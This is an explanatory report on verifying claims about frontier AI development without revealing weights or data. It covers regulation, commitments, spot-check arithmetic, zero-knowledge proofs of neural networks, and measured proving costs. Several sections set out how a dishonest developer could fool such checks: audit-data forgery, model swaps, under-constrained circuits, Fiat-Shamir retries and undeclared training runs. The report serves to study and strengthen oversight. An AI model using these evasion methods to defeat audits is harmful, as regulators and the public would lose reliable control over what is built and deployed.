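# What privacy-preserving verification can and cannot establish about frontier AI development

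## What outsiders want to check about AI development, and what developers want to keep secret

Privacy-preserving verification is a family of methods for checking a claim about an AI system without seeing the model, data or code behind it. A developer might want to show a regulator that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, or show a customer that the model now answering questions is the one an outside laboratory tested earlier. Sharing the model and training records would settle much of both questions, but developers guard those files closely, often for reasons the regulator shares.

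Most of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. To train such a model, a developer runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images and other data, gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, the chip often used as a unit of computing capacity, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a training run, so 10,000 of them would need about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP.

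The prover is the party making a claim, usually a developer or a data centre operator, and the verifier is the party checking it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes both terms from computer security and applies them to companies and states.

### Who wants to check

European regulators already rely on AI companies to report their own training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Developers of such models take on extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks. The developer counts the compute itself and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will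 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The Commission may also designate a model that nobody reported, if it finds out about the model. Outsiders have little chance to notice models that a company never releases, though the Act may cover those too, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But providers answer these requests by reporting on themselves again, and the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when Stan (2026)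 wrote *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

In the United States, the demand for outside checks comes from a pledge rather than a statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Companies are to run internal controls on their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31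 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are to audit against. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

Rival governments have the hardest version of the problem. A state that slows its own AI work while a competitor carries on may lose ground and gain no safety, so it has little reason to agree to limits it cannot check. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, and point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a deal that better methods of checking missiles helped to make possible. Interest is growing. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety; the EU backs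 it and Washington resists international regulation, Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. (Amodo builds verification hardware and stands to gain from the demand it describes.)

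Experts disagree about how far away such tools are. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert opinion on interstate checks that rely on special hardware ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

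### What has to stay secret

Weights are the most valuable secret and the easiest to lose in full, because anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. They can often also retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a government worried about dangerous models has its own reason not to want inspectors to keep copies. Developers also want to protect their algorithms, which include the model's design, the settings of the training run, and the techniques that make training cheaper. Many of these would fit on a page, and an inspector who has read them can't be made to forget them.

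Developers also want to keep their data secret. A training set may contain material that the developer licensed, paid people to write or prefers not to disclose, along with personal information about people who never dealt with the company. Customers' prompts and the answers they receive can include medical questions and unreleased source code, so a verifier who samples a service's traffic to see which model is running would be reading private exchanges.

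Verifiers also need to keep some things secret. If an evaluator's private test leaks, a developer can train on the questions, and the score is no longer a reliable measure of the model's ability. Some tests also contain hazardous or classified material. The research group FAR.AI co-hosted a meeting of over 100 verification researchers in May 2026. Its account of the meeting, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes a talk about audits in which the developer does not share the model and the auditor does not share the test.

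How much of this secrecy is negotiable depends on who is asking. A company can let its auditor into the building under a confidentiality agreement that a court will enforce. A regulator has legal powers and a legal duty to keep what it learns confidential. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement with each other, and the UN board warns that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. Sometimes the true answer is itself sensitive. For example, a developer may be willing to show that its training compute fell below a threshold, but not by how much.

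Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing only what developers sell is not enough, although it would be simpler because anyone can send questions to a public chatbot. Such testing misses large deployments that never reach the public. A dishonest operator might also recognise the tester and answer with a better-behaved model. Finally, some questions concern how a developer built the model, which its answers may not reveal.

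### Seven claims

Regulators, auditors and states ask for different things, but most of what they ask comes down to seven claims.

| Claim | What a developer might assert |
|---|---|
| Compute used | "We trained this model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold." |
| Model identity | "Every answer our service gave in November came from the weights that the auditor tested." |
| Evaluation results | "This model scored 12% on the agreed biological-weapons test, with the agreed prompts and tools." |
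| Data provenance | "We trained this model on these 14 datasets, and we had a licence for each of them." |
| Undeclared training runs | "We carried out no other training run above 10^25 FLOP this year." |
| Intent | "We are building this model for drug discovery and do not plan to use it for weapons." |
| Downstream use | "Nobody is using our model to break into computer networks." |

Practical rules usually combine several of these. A rule that companies may deploy only tested models requires checking an evaluation result and then the model's identity, because otherwise a company could test one model and deploy another. Amodo's example that a group of chips is "only being used for inference and not training" is a claim about undeclared training runs in one building. Baker and colleagues consider possible international rules ranging from compulsory tests to outright halts, and find that much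 of the verification work is the same for each. The verifier has to establish which models, data and code the developer really used, and can then run whatever tests the rule requires. They also caution that even if a verifier establishes beyond doubt that a model scored below some limit, the limit itself may be wrong.

### Fixing a file without showing it

Before anyone can check a claim about a model, both sides have to agree on which file it refers to. They do this with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties the claim to one file without revealing the file's contents.

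The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The common function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" produces a string that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string, or to work backwards from a string to an unknown file.

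Suppose a developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights on 1 March, and an evaluator tests that model the same week. In June, a dispute arises over whether the developer has since swapped the model. Someone both sides trust computes the fingerprint of the weights now in use, which will match the one from March only if every weight is unchanged. The public learns nothing about the weights in the process.

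Hashing alone may not hide the contents of a short file. If a developer commits to the sentence "we used 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP", a rival can hash that sentence with every plausible number and see which result matches. To prevent this, the developer can attach a long random string before hashing and keep the string secret until it opens the commitment. For long records, such as the log of a training run, the developer can also arrange the fingerprints of the entries in a tree. It can then reveal one entry out of a million without revealing the other entries, and prove with about 20 fingerprints that the entry was in the log when it made the commitment.

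A commitment prevents a developer from substituting a different file later, but it doesn't guarantee that the file's contents are true. The developer can commit to a fabricated log, or to weights it has never run.

### Correctness and completeness

The truth of the claim "The weights with this fingerprint score 12% on the test with that fingerprint" depends only on two committed files and a stated scoring procedure. Such claims are well suited to a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone carried out a stated computation on committed data correctly and reveals nothing else about the data. The claim "The weights with this fingerprint are running in our data centre in Iowa" also depends on what is in the data centre, which no computation on the file can reveal. The verifier needs evidence that ties the file to the machines, and one candidate is attestation, a signed statement by the hardware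 about the code and data on it. "We trained nothing else" is harder still to verify, because there is no file to check.

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the prover had to declare. If a developer accurately declares 40 training runs but omits a 41st that the rules covered, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Baker and colleagues, starting from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, divide the verifier's task similarly. For declared activity, the verifier checks that models and outputs were produced as the prover claims and that they have the required properties. For undeclared activity, it checks that all the work of known data centres is accounted for and that there are no hidden data centres. The check on known data centres, called compute accounting, tests whether the declared workloads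 add up to the full capacity of the chips.

A prover who means to cheat will do it wherever the risk of discovery is lowest. If a scheme would catch a false log entry 99% of the time and a hidden data centre 5% of the time, it would catch a cheat who knows the scheme only about 5% of the time. Baker and colleagues note that this rule of thumb leaves out a prover who commits small violations in several places at once. Better checks on declared work don't raise the lower figure, and much of the field's technical progress has been on declared work.

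### How far a spot check goes

A verifier seldom has the time or computing power to redo everything in a log. It can make a spot check instead, picking entries at random and examining only those. Let f be the fraction of entries that are false and k the number the verifier draws. Each draw lands on a true entry with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all k draws miss every false entry is

(1 − f)^k.

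To reduce that chance to a small value ε, the verifier needs about k = ln(1/ε)/f draws. For f = 1% and ε = 10^−20, this is 46.05/0.01, or 4,605 draws, and the chance is then 0.99^4,605, or about 8 × 10^−21. The number of draws does not depend on the length of the log, so 4,605 are enough for a log of a billion entries as well as for a log of a million, where they cover less than half a percent of the entries.

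The chance of detection falls quickly as the share of false entries shrinks. With the same 4,605 draws, a prover who falsifies one entry in a thousand escapes detection about 1% of the time, one who falsifies one in ten thousand escapes about 63% of the time, and one who falsifies one in a million escapes more than 99% of the time. Spot checks therefore suit claims that a prover can only fake on a large scale, such as total training compute, where hiding half the work means falsifying much of the log. They suit data provenance less well if the violation is a single forbidden file. Baker and colleagues similarly treat a rule about 90% of a model's training data as verifiable with their methods, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

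For this arithmetic to hold, a real scheme must also meet three conditions. The prover must commit to the whole log before learning which entries the verifier will pick, or it could fix only those entries. The picks must be truly random. The verifier must also recognise a false entry when it sees one. If it does so only half the time, f in the formula becomes f/2, and the chance of missing every false entry in 4,605 draws rises from about 10^−20 to about 10^−10. That is still tiny, but more draws won't help the verifier catch entries that the prover has designed to pass the check every time.

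Every sample comes from the log, so sampling cannot find a 41st training run that the developer never recorded, even if k is raised from 4,605 to cover every entry.

### The evidence available

The evidence that bears on the seven claims is of several kinds:

- mathematical proofs about computations on committed data, and measurements of what they cost
- designs for recording a training run so that a verifier can recompute parts of it
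- attestation by chips, and the attacks that researchers have mounted against it
- experiments that tell one model from another by its outputs, or training from inference by physical signals such as power use
- pilots in which evaluators tested models under confidentiality
- tests for whether particular data went into a model
- estimates of how many chips a state or company could hide, and the history of arms control
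- records of what people have done with models after release

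## What a zero-knowledge proof of a neural network says

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that its committed weights turned a given input into a given output without revealing the weights. Every such proof is based on a relation, an exact condition that links public data (the statement) to private data (the witness). For a neural network, the statement might consist of a fingerprint of the weights, an input and an output, and the witness is the weights.

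*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out three properties that a proof system needs. The first, completeness, means that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol. It is unrelated to whether a declaration is complete. The second, soundness, means that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with a tiny probability. Auditors usually want a stronger form, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who succeeds must hold a witness. The difference matters here because many files share any given fingerprint, even though nobody can find two of them, so a proof that suitable weights merely exist would mean little.

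Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this precisely by requiring a simulator, a procedure that produces realistic transcripts of the exchange without the secret data, in this case the model's weights. The verifier cannot learn the weights from a transcript it could have produced without them.

### One layer, step by step

A layer of a language model mostly multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a non-linear function to the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in proofs of such networks: commitments, the sumcheck protocol and table lookups.

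The developer first commits to the weights. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a system for proving that an answer came from a particular language model, the provider does this by publishing the root hash of a hash tree over all the weights, and the verifier uses that hash to identify the model.

The verifier next checks the matrix product. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices directly takes about 7 × 10^10 multiplications. To avoid this, the verifier checks one random combination of the entries in the result. That combination is a sum of 4,096 products, and the sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about such a sum to a claim about a single value at a random point. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented the protocol in the early 1990s, and *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives the steps in the form used below.

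In an example with four terms, the secret weights are 3, 1, 4 and 2, the inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 4, and the prover claims that the sum of their products is 23. Two bits, a and b, number the positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. The polynomial W(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b gives the four weights, and X(a, b) = 2 − a + 3b gives the four inputs. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap round after 100 and −6 is the same as 95.

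In round 1, the prover sums W × X over b only, which leaves a polynomial in a. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim, then picks a random number, here 3, as the value of a. They do the same for b in round 2, with the random number 2. The table shows both rounds for an honest prover and for one who claims 24.

| Step | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
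| Claimed sum | 23 | 24 |
| Round 1 polynomial | 11 + 3a − 2a² | 11 + 4a − 2a² |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 11 + 12 = 23 | 11 + 13 = 24 |
| Value at a = 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Round 2 polynomial | −6 + 20b − 6b² | −6 + 23b − 6b² |
| Values at 0 and 1 | −6 + 8 = 2 | −6 + 11 = 5 |
| Value at b = 2 | 10 | 16 |
| W(3, 2) × X(3, 2) | 2 × 5 = 10, accept | 10, not 16, reject |

The cheating prover passes every check but the last. To support a false total, it has to send a polynomial that differs from the true one, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. It therefore escapes detection for at most 2 of the 101 possible random numbers in each round, which gives it a chance of at most about 4% over both rounds. In general, the chance is at most n × d / |F|, where n is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomial and |F| is the number of values the verifier can draw from (*Formal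 Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024)). A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, so with about 2^256 possible values, a common size, the bound is roughly 2 × 10^−76.

For the last check the verifier needs W(3, 2), but it doesn't have the weights. The prover sends the value, which is 2, along with an opening, a short proof that the polynomial behind the published commitment has that value at that point. The prover couldn't have chosen weights to fit the point (3, 2), because it committed to them before anyone drew the point.

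Sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge, as the standards initiative ZKProof (2020) points out. In the example, the first polynomial equals 11 at a = 0, so a verifier who knows the inputs learns that twice the first weight plus five times the second is 11. A few thousand such equations would reveal a lot about the weights. Systems that need secrecy therefore hide the prover's messages, for instance by committing to them and proving that the hidden values pass the verifier's checks.

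That leaves the non-linear function, such as the exponential inside softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Expressing an exponential takes many additions and multiplications, so the system's designer writes out a table of permitted input–output pairs in advance. Wang's tables have 65,536 rows, so over a range from −8 to 8, neighboring inputs are about 0.00024 apart. If the layer feeds −1.5 into the exponential, the prover has to prove that the pair (−1.5, 0.2231) is in the table without revealing it. In a common design, the prover commits to all the pairs it used and to how often it used each row, and a check at a random point compares the two lists.

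NanoZK gives each layer its own proof and links the layers with commitments, so the verifier can check that each layer's output is the next layer's input. For a 32-layer model, Wang puts an upper bound of about 3 × 10^−37 on the probability that a false result passes, provided that the hash function is as hard to break, and the underlying mathematical problem as hard to solve, as cryptographers believe.

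### What a valid proof establishes

Suppose that every check passes. The verifier may then conclude the following, and nothing more:

*The prover knows weights W and a random string ρ such that Commit(W; ρ) = c and F(W, x) = y.*

Here c is the published fingerprint, x is the input, y is the output, and F is the full specification of the network, including its rounding rules and lookup tables. In most systems F is public, so zero knowledge hides the weights but not the number and size of the layers, which a developer may also want to keep secret. The developer could commit to F as well as the weights and keep both hidden, but then the verifier would need some other reason to believe that F is a language model and not a few lines of code that print y.

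*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for verified computing in general. Such methods can certify that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website and processed it as specified, but not that the report was accurate.

The proof does not show whether the committed weights are the ones in use. As a remedy, Luck and colleagues describe sending each customer a proof, tied to the certified fingerprint, along with the answer. This works for every answer that comes with a proof, but a proof takes far longer to generate than an answer, so a provider is unlikely to provide one for every answer.

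The relation may also fail to capture what the rule-maker cares about. Luck and colleagues built models that could pass a cryptographic audit requiring 99% accuracy on the audit data, but that scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. The proof system worked correctly, but the provider had seen the audit data beforehand, forged training data to suit it, and then trained the model honestly on the forgeries. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the attack. Six of the nine published auditing schemes that the team examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their fix is to change the audit procedure so that the auditor tests on data independent of both the model and its training data, for example by drawing a fresh test set after the developer has committed. This helps when the rule concerns accuracy on a known kind of data, but not when it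 bans "dangerous" models, because someone first has to decide which computation would measure danger.

Nor does a proof reveal whether other computations took place, even if it covers an entire training run.

### The chip and the proof do different arithmetic

AI chips compute in floating point, a format like scientific notation that keeps a few significant digits and rounds after every operation. The order of operations therefore affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0 because rounding removes the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Programmers usually can't control the order in which a graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, so the same program on the same chip can give slightly different answers on two runs.

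Proof systems such as the one above work with whole numbers modulo a prime. In the provers that Xia and colleagues measured, developers had first converted the model to integers or fixed point, where each number is a whole multiple of a small unit. With a unit of 0.01, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 1,924, which the system has to divide by 100 to return to the original scale. The result is rounded to 19, or 0.19, while the true product is 0.1924.

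Most proofs of neural networks are therefore about a fixed-point version of the model. This version can be very close to the original. Wang found that 16-bit tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 10^−4. But perplexity is an average. Where two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ too. If a provider serves answers from the floating-point model and proves them with the fixed-point version, its honest answers will sometimes not match the proven ones. It could avoid this by serving the fixed-point version, but it would give up the arithmetic its chips are fastest at. Some researchers have encoded floating-point operations inside the proof, which requires more computation and doesn't determine the order in which a parallel chip adds numbers.

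*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) changes the protocol instead of the model. The verifier checks that two values are within a small tolerance of each other, rather than equal, and both prover and verifier may round as they go. This lets a prover cheat in a new way, by shrinking its error over several rounds. In exact sumcheck, a prover that starts with a false claim is stuck with one unless it gets lucky in some round. In the approximate version, a prover whose claim is off by 1,000 might reduce the error to 200 in the next round and to 40 in the one after, until it fits within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues prove that a large enough error is very unlikely to shrink that far.

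The protection requires a lot of precision. For a sum of about a billion terms, the verifier's tolerance must be 2^111 times finer than the target error to catch cheating half the time, and about 2^227 times finer to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. AI chips do most of their work in 8 or 16 bits, and the prover would have to compute its messages at much higher precision than that. Bitan and colleagues expect the method to reduce the work elsewhere because it doesn't require translating the whole computation into exact arithmetic. They did not provide a commitment scheme that tolerates rounding or extend the method from single sums to whole circuits.

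*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied the extension a year later, for circuits made of layers of additions and multiplications, and added a zero-knowledge version. Its verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within a small distance of the exact result, and almost always rejects answers beyond a larger distance. Between those distances it may do either. The extra precision needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The result is theoretical, and it concerns closeness to the exact mathematical answer, not to what a particular chip computed. This is a drawback for checking a model's identity, because the proof will still pass if a provider swaps in a more coarsely rounded copy that is cheaper to run and whose answers stay within the tolerance.

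### How false proofs get accepted

A soundness theorem covers a protocol on paper, not the software the verifier relies on. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) analysed 141 vulnerabilities reported in such software between 2018 and 2024, and they object to the common view that proof systems are "just math".

One common flaw is the under-constrained circuit. To prove a computation, engineers write it as a set of equations, the circuit, and the prover shows that it has values that satisfy all of them. If an equation is missing, wrong values can satisfy the rest. In the fixed-point division above, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit requires that 1,924 = 100q + r. The intended solution is q = 19 and r = 24, but q = 5 and r = 1,424 also fits, so a prover could pass off 0.05 as the product of 0.37 and 0.52. Range checks remove the false solutions by confining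 q and r to suitable intervals. Software that converts neural networks to circuits has to add such checks in many places, as *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes for the frameworks ezkl and zkml.

The cryptocurrency Zcash's Orchard system uses zero-knowledge proofs to validate private payments. Because of a missing equation, one part of its circuit accepted false inputs from May 2022 until an emergency fix on 1 June 2026, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*. A researcher working with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw and used it on a private test network to create unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) records that the error was in a shared code library. Shielded Labs, which disclosed the flaw, thinks earlier exploitation is unlikely but can't easily rule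 it out, because Orchard's privacy hides the evidence (The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*). A regulator who found such a flaw in a scheme for AI models would likewise have years of accepted proofs and no way to tell from them which were false.

Another weakness comes from how the random numbers are generated. In the sumcheck example, the verifier drew 3 and 2 while the prover waited. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, developers use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover gets each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. Security then depends on the hash outputs behaving like random numbers. In 2025 the cryptographers Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that, for a proof system of a standard type, there are programs for which a prover can produce an accepted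 proof of a false output, whatever hash function the designers pick.

Those programs are built for the purpose, and an ordinary transformer isn't one of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks (*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*). It is still a reason for the verifier to choose the circuit, or at least inspect it, instead of accepting whatever the developer submits. A regulator can also avoid Fiat–Shamir by drawing the random numbers live, but the record of that exchange won't convince anyone who wasn't there.

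Approximate sumcheck is more vulnerable on this point. A prover that gets its random numbers by hashing its own messages can discard an unfavorable number, alter the message and try again in private. According to Bitan and colleagues' analysis, a 30-round protocol that accepts a cheating prover once in a billion attempts when the verifier draws the numbers may give that prover roughly a one-in-four chance of progress in each round. With unlimited retries, the prover could easily succeed at those odds. Designers would have to add still more precision to compensate.

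### What audits and formal verification add

Engineers can look for these errors before anyone relies on the software. Human audits find many of them, but not all. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) ran an automated tester on six zero-knowledge virtual machines, which prove the execution of ordinary programs. The tester found eleven bugs in three of them. One of the bugs, in a product that had already been through audits, earned a $50,000 bounty.

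Automated tools for finding circuit bugs do worse than their reputation suggests. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *SoK*, tested six of them on 70 known bugs in circuits written in one popular language. Given only the faulty code, the tools together caught 32 of the 70. In the original projects, where an auditor would encounter the bugs, the tools caught 11 of the 56 that still compiled. They caught none of the errors in a circuit's overall design.

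Formal verification is a stronger defense against under-constrained circuits than searching for examples of them. Engineers write a mathematical proof that every solution of the equations corresponds to a correct run of the program, and a computer checks the proof. A successful proof rules out under-constrained circuits altogether. The method may suit neural networks better than blockchains, since a large model repeats a few operations (matrix product, lookup, rescaling) many thousands of times, and engineers could verify each one once. Researchers have also formally verified the sumcheck protocol.

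Existing formal verification efforts cover parts of a system, usually the equations. Kolozyan and colleagues list what they still trust without proof, including the tool that copies the equations from the real software into the proof checker. The verification of OpenVM, a virtual machine, assumes that the lookup argument connecting its components is sound. The proof checker also can't detect a misstated theorem, and will certify it if the proof is valid. Two rival states would each need their own experts to read the theorem, and each would need to build the verifier's software itself from code that both have inspected.

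## Measured costs of zero-knowledge proofs for large neural networks

Making a zero-knowledge proof about a model takes far more computing than running the model. The ratio between the two, called the overhead, was for years the main reason to dismiss the method for large models. In 2024, the system zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, developed with cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100.

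Proofs of inference are therefore becoming cheap enough for some practical uses. Proofs of training have improved much less.

### Four causes of cost

Proof systems use much larger numbers than AI chips do, which is the first of four causes that Xia and colleagues describe. AI chips multiply 8- and 16-bit numbers in circuits designed for whole matrices, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. A chip that handles 32 bits at a time must split each 256-bit number into eight pieces, so multiplying two of them by the usual method takes 64 small multiplications, and the chip must then reduce the result modulo a prime. Newer proof systems use 31- to 64-bit numbers, and a few have begun to run on the matrix circuits.

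A proof also has to account for every number the model computes. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (the parts that relate tokens to one another) and reads 2,048 tokens. Comparing every token with every other in every head gives 2,048 × 2,048 × 32 × 32 scores, or about 4.3 billion, and each score needs a table lookup for its exponential. Training adds gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. All these numbers can take up far more memory than the model itself. To prove one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) for a 7-billion-weight model, one system allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the weights.

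The prover must commit to most of these numbers as well as the weights. Each commitment requires encoding and hashing the data, or combining it through elliptic-curve arithmetic. In one test, a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to and prove a single polynomial with about 268 million coefficients.

The fourth cause is data movement. When the numbers don't fit in the graphics chip's memory, the system has to send them to the host computer or to disk and fetch them again when the verifier asks for an opening.

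### What six systems spent their time on

Xia and colleagues ran six publicly available systems and found that the slowest of these steps varies with the system and the length of the input. When zkLLM proved one layer of a 7-billion-weight model on 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the longest, at 36% of the total time. At 2,048 tokens, recomputing the model in the proof's own arithmetic took 44% and opening commitments took 26%.

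VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning steps, took about 11.5 seconds to open the commitments to the fixed weights of a 7-billion-weight model, whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the intermediate values took 6 seconds for the short input and 55 seconds for the long one. Part of the proving time is therefore fixed, and a long input spreads it over more tokens.

Moving data took at most 8% of the time in the team's measurements, but memory limited what could run. One fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-weight model needed 45 gigabytes, which was too much for a 40-gigabyte chip. On an 80-gigabyte chip, it finished in 327 seconds. DeepProve, which proves whole generated answers, used 260 gigabytes of server memory for a model with 0.27 billion weights and an input of 1,024 tokens. It failed on a 7-billion-weight model in every configuration the team tried.

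The team's results broadly agree with what developers had reported. DeepProve ran at 57 tokens per minute, compared with the 64 its developers reported for the same setting. For zkLLM, the team extrapolated from one layer to about 25 minutes for the full 7-billion-weight model, nearly twice what the developers reported for the 13-billion-weight one, though on different hardware and settings. In the version of zkLLM's code that the team reworked for its speed tests, someone could also change the values of the weights and the proof would still pass. Timing that code therefore shows how long the arithmetic takes, but not how long a complete proof of model identity would take.

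A faster component speeds up the whole proof by less than the headline figure its developers report. The team made four software changes to speed up zkLLM, but together they cut its proving time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some of them slowed it down. One published design for graphics chips made sumcheck eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because the commitments then took most of the time. Of the 20 hardware designs the team reviewed, developers had tried only three on neural networks, all older image models.

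In the same study, Xia and colleagues give overheads of 249 to 341 times for zkLLM and 5,000 to 11,100 times for VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model, but both ranges seem to compare proving time with a mismatched plain run. For zkLLM, dividing the 47.8 seconds of proving time for one layer by 249 implies a plain run of 0.19 seconds, which is about what an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100, needs for all 32 layers. The overhead for the whole model would then be closer to 8,000 times. For VeriLoRA, dividing 253 seconds by 11,100 implies a plain run of 0.023 seconds, but an A100 would need about 0.18 seconds for the full step even at its theoretical peak speed. VeriLoRA's developers report an overhead of about 1,000 times, which fits the hardware better.

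### Published results

The table below lists the main systems. Most of its figures come from Xia and colleagues, who collected them from the developers. The figures for NanoZK and the size of zkGPT's proofs come from Wang, and the figures for Kaizen and zkLLMPoT come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The entry for the company Attestable comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which describes the company's technical post. zkLLM and Kaizen date from 2024 and are included for historical context. The systems differ in hardware, input length and level of security, so their times can't be used to rank them.

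| System | Model | Hardware | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024, historical) | 13 billion weights | One A100 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | CPU server | One pass | 21.8 s | 101 kB |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion; Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | CPU servers | A whole generated answer | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | 13–18 MB for Gemma 3 |
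| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | CPU server | A whole generated sequence, 512 tokens | About 0.3 s per token | – |
| NanoZK (2026) | One small layer, 128 numbers wide | One CPU | One pass through the layer | 94 s | 5.7 kB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | Inference on a 16,000-token sequence | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | Inference | 110 tokens per second | – |
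| Kaizen (2024, historical) | Image classifier, 0.01 billion | – | One training step | 882 s | 1.6 MB |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | 3–13 billion | One A100 | One fine-tuning step | 122–249 s | – |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | One A100 | The main operations of one pass over 512 tokens | 131 s | 17–20 MB at 1.1–1.5 billion |

Two of these results cover less than a full model. Wang measured NanoZK on complete layers only up to a width of 128, while the smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768. Based on how the times grew, he projects that proving each GPT-2 layer would take about 68 seconds on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence. The proofs would total only about 83 kB, but checking them would take about six minutes on a single thread.

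Liang and colleagues built zkLLMPoT to certify how well a committed model scores on text that an auditor chooses. They timed its operations separately, on arrays of artificial numbers sized to match real models, and added up the results. For some non-linear functions, they estimated the times from a curve fitted to measurements at other sizes. Their figure of 131 seconds is therefore an estimate for the parts they covered, not the measured time for one complete proof.

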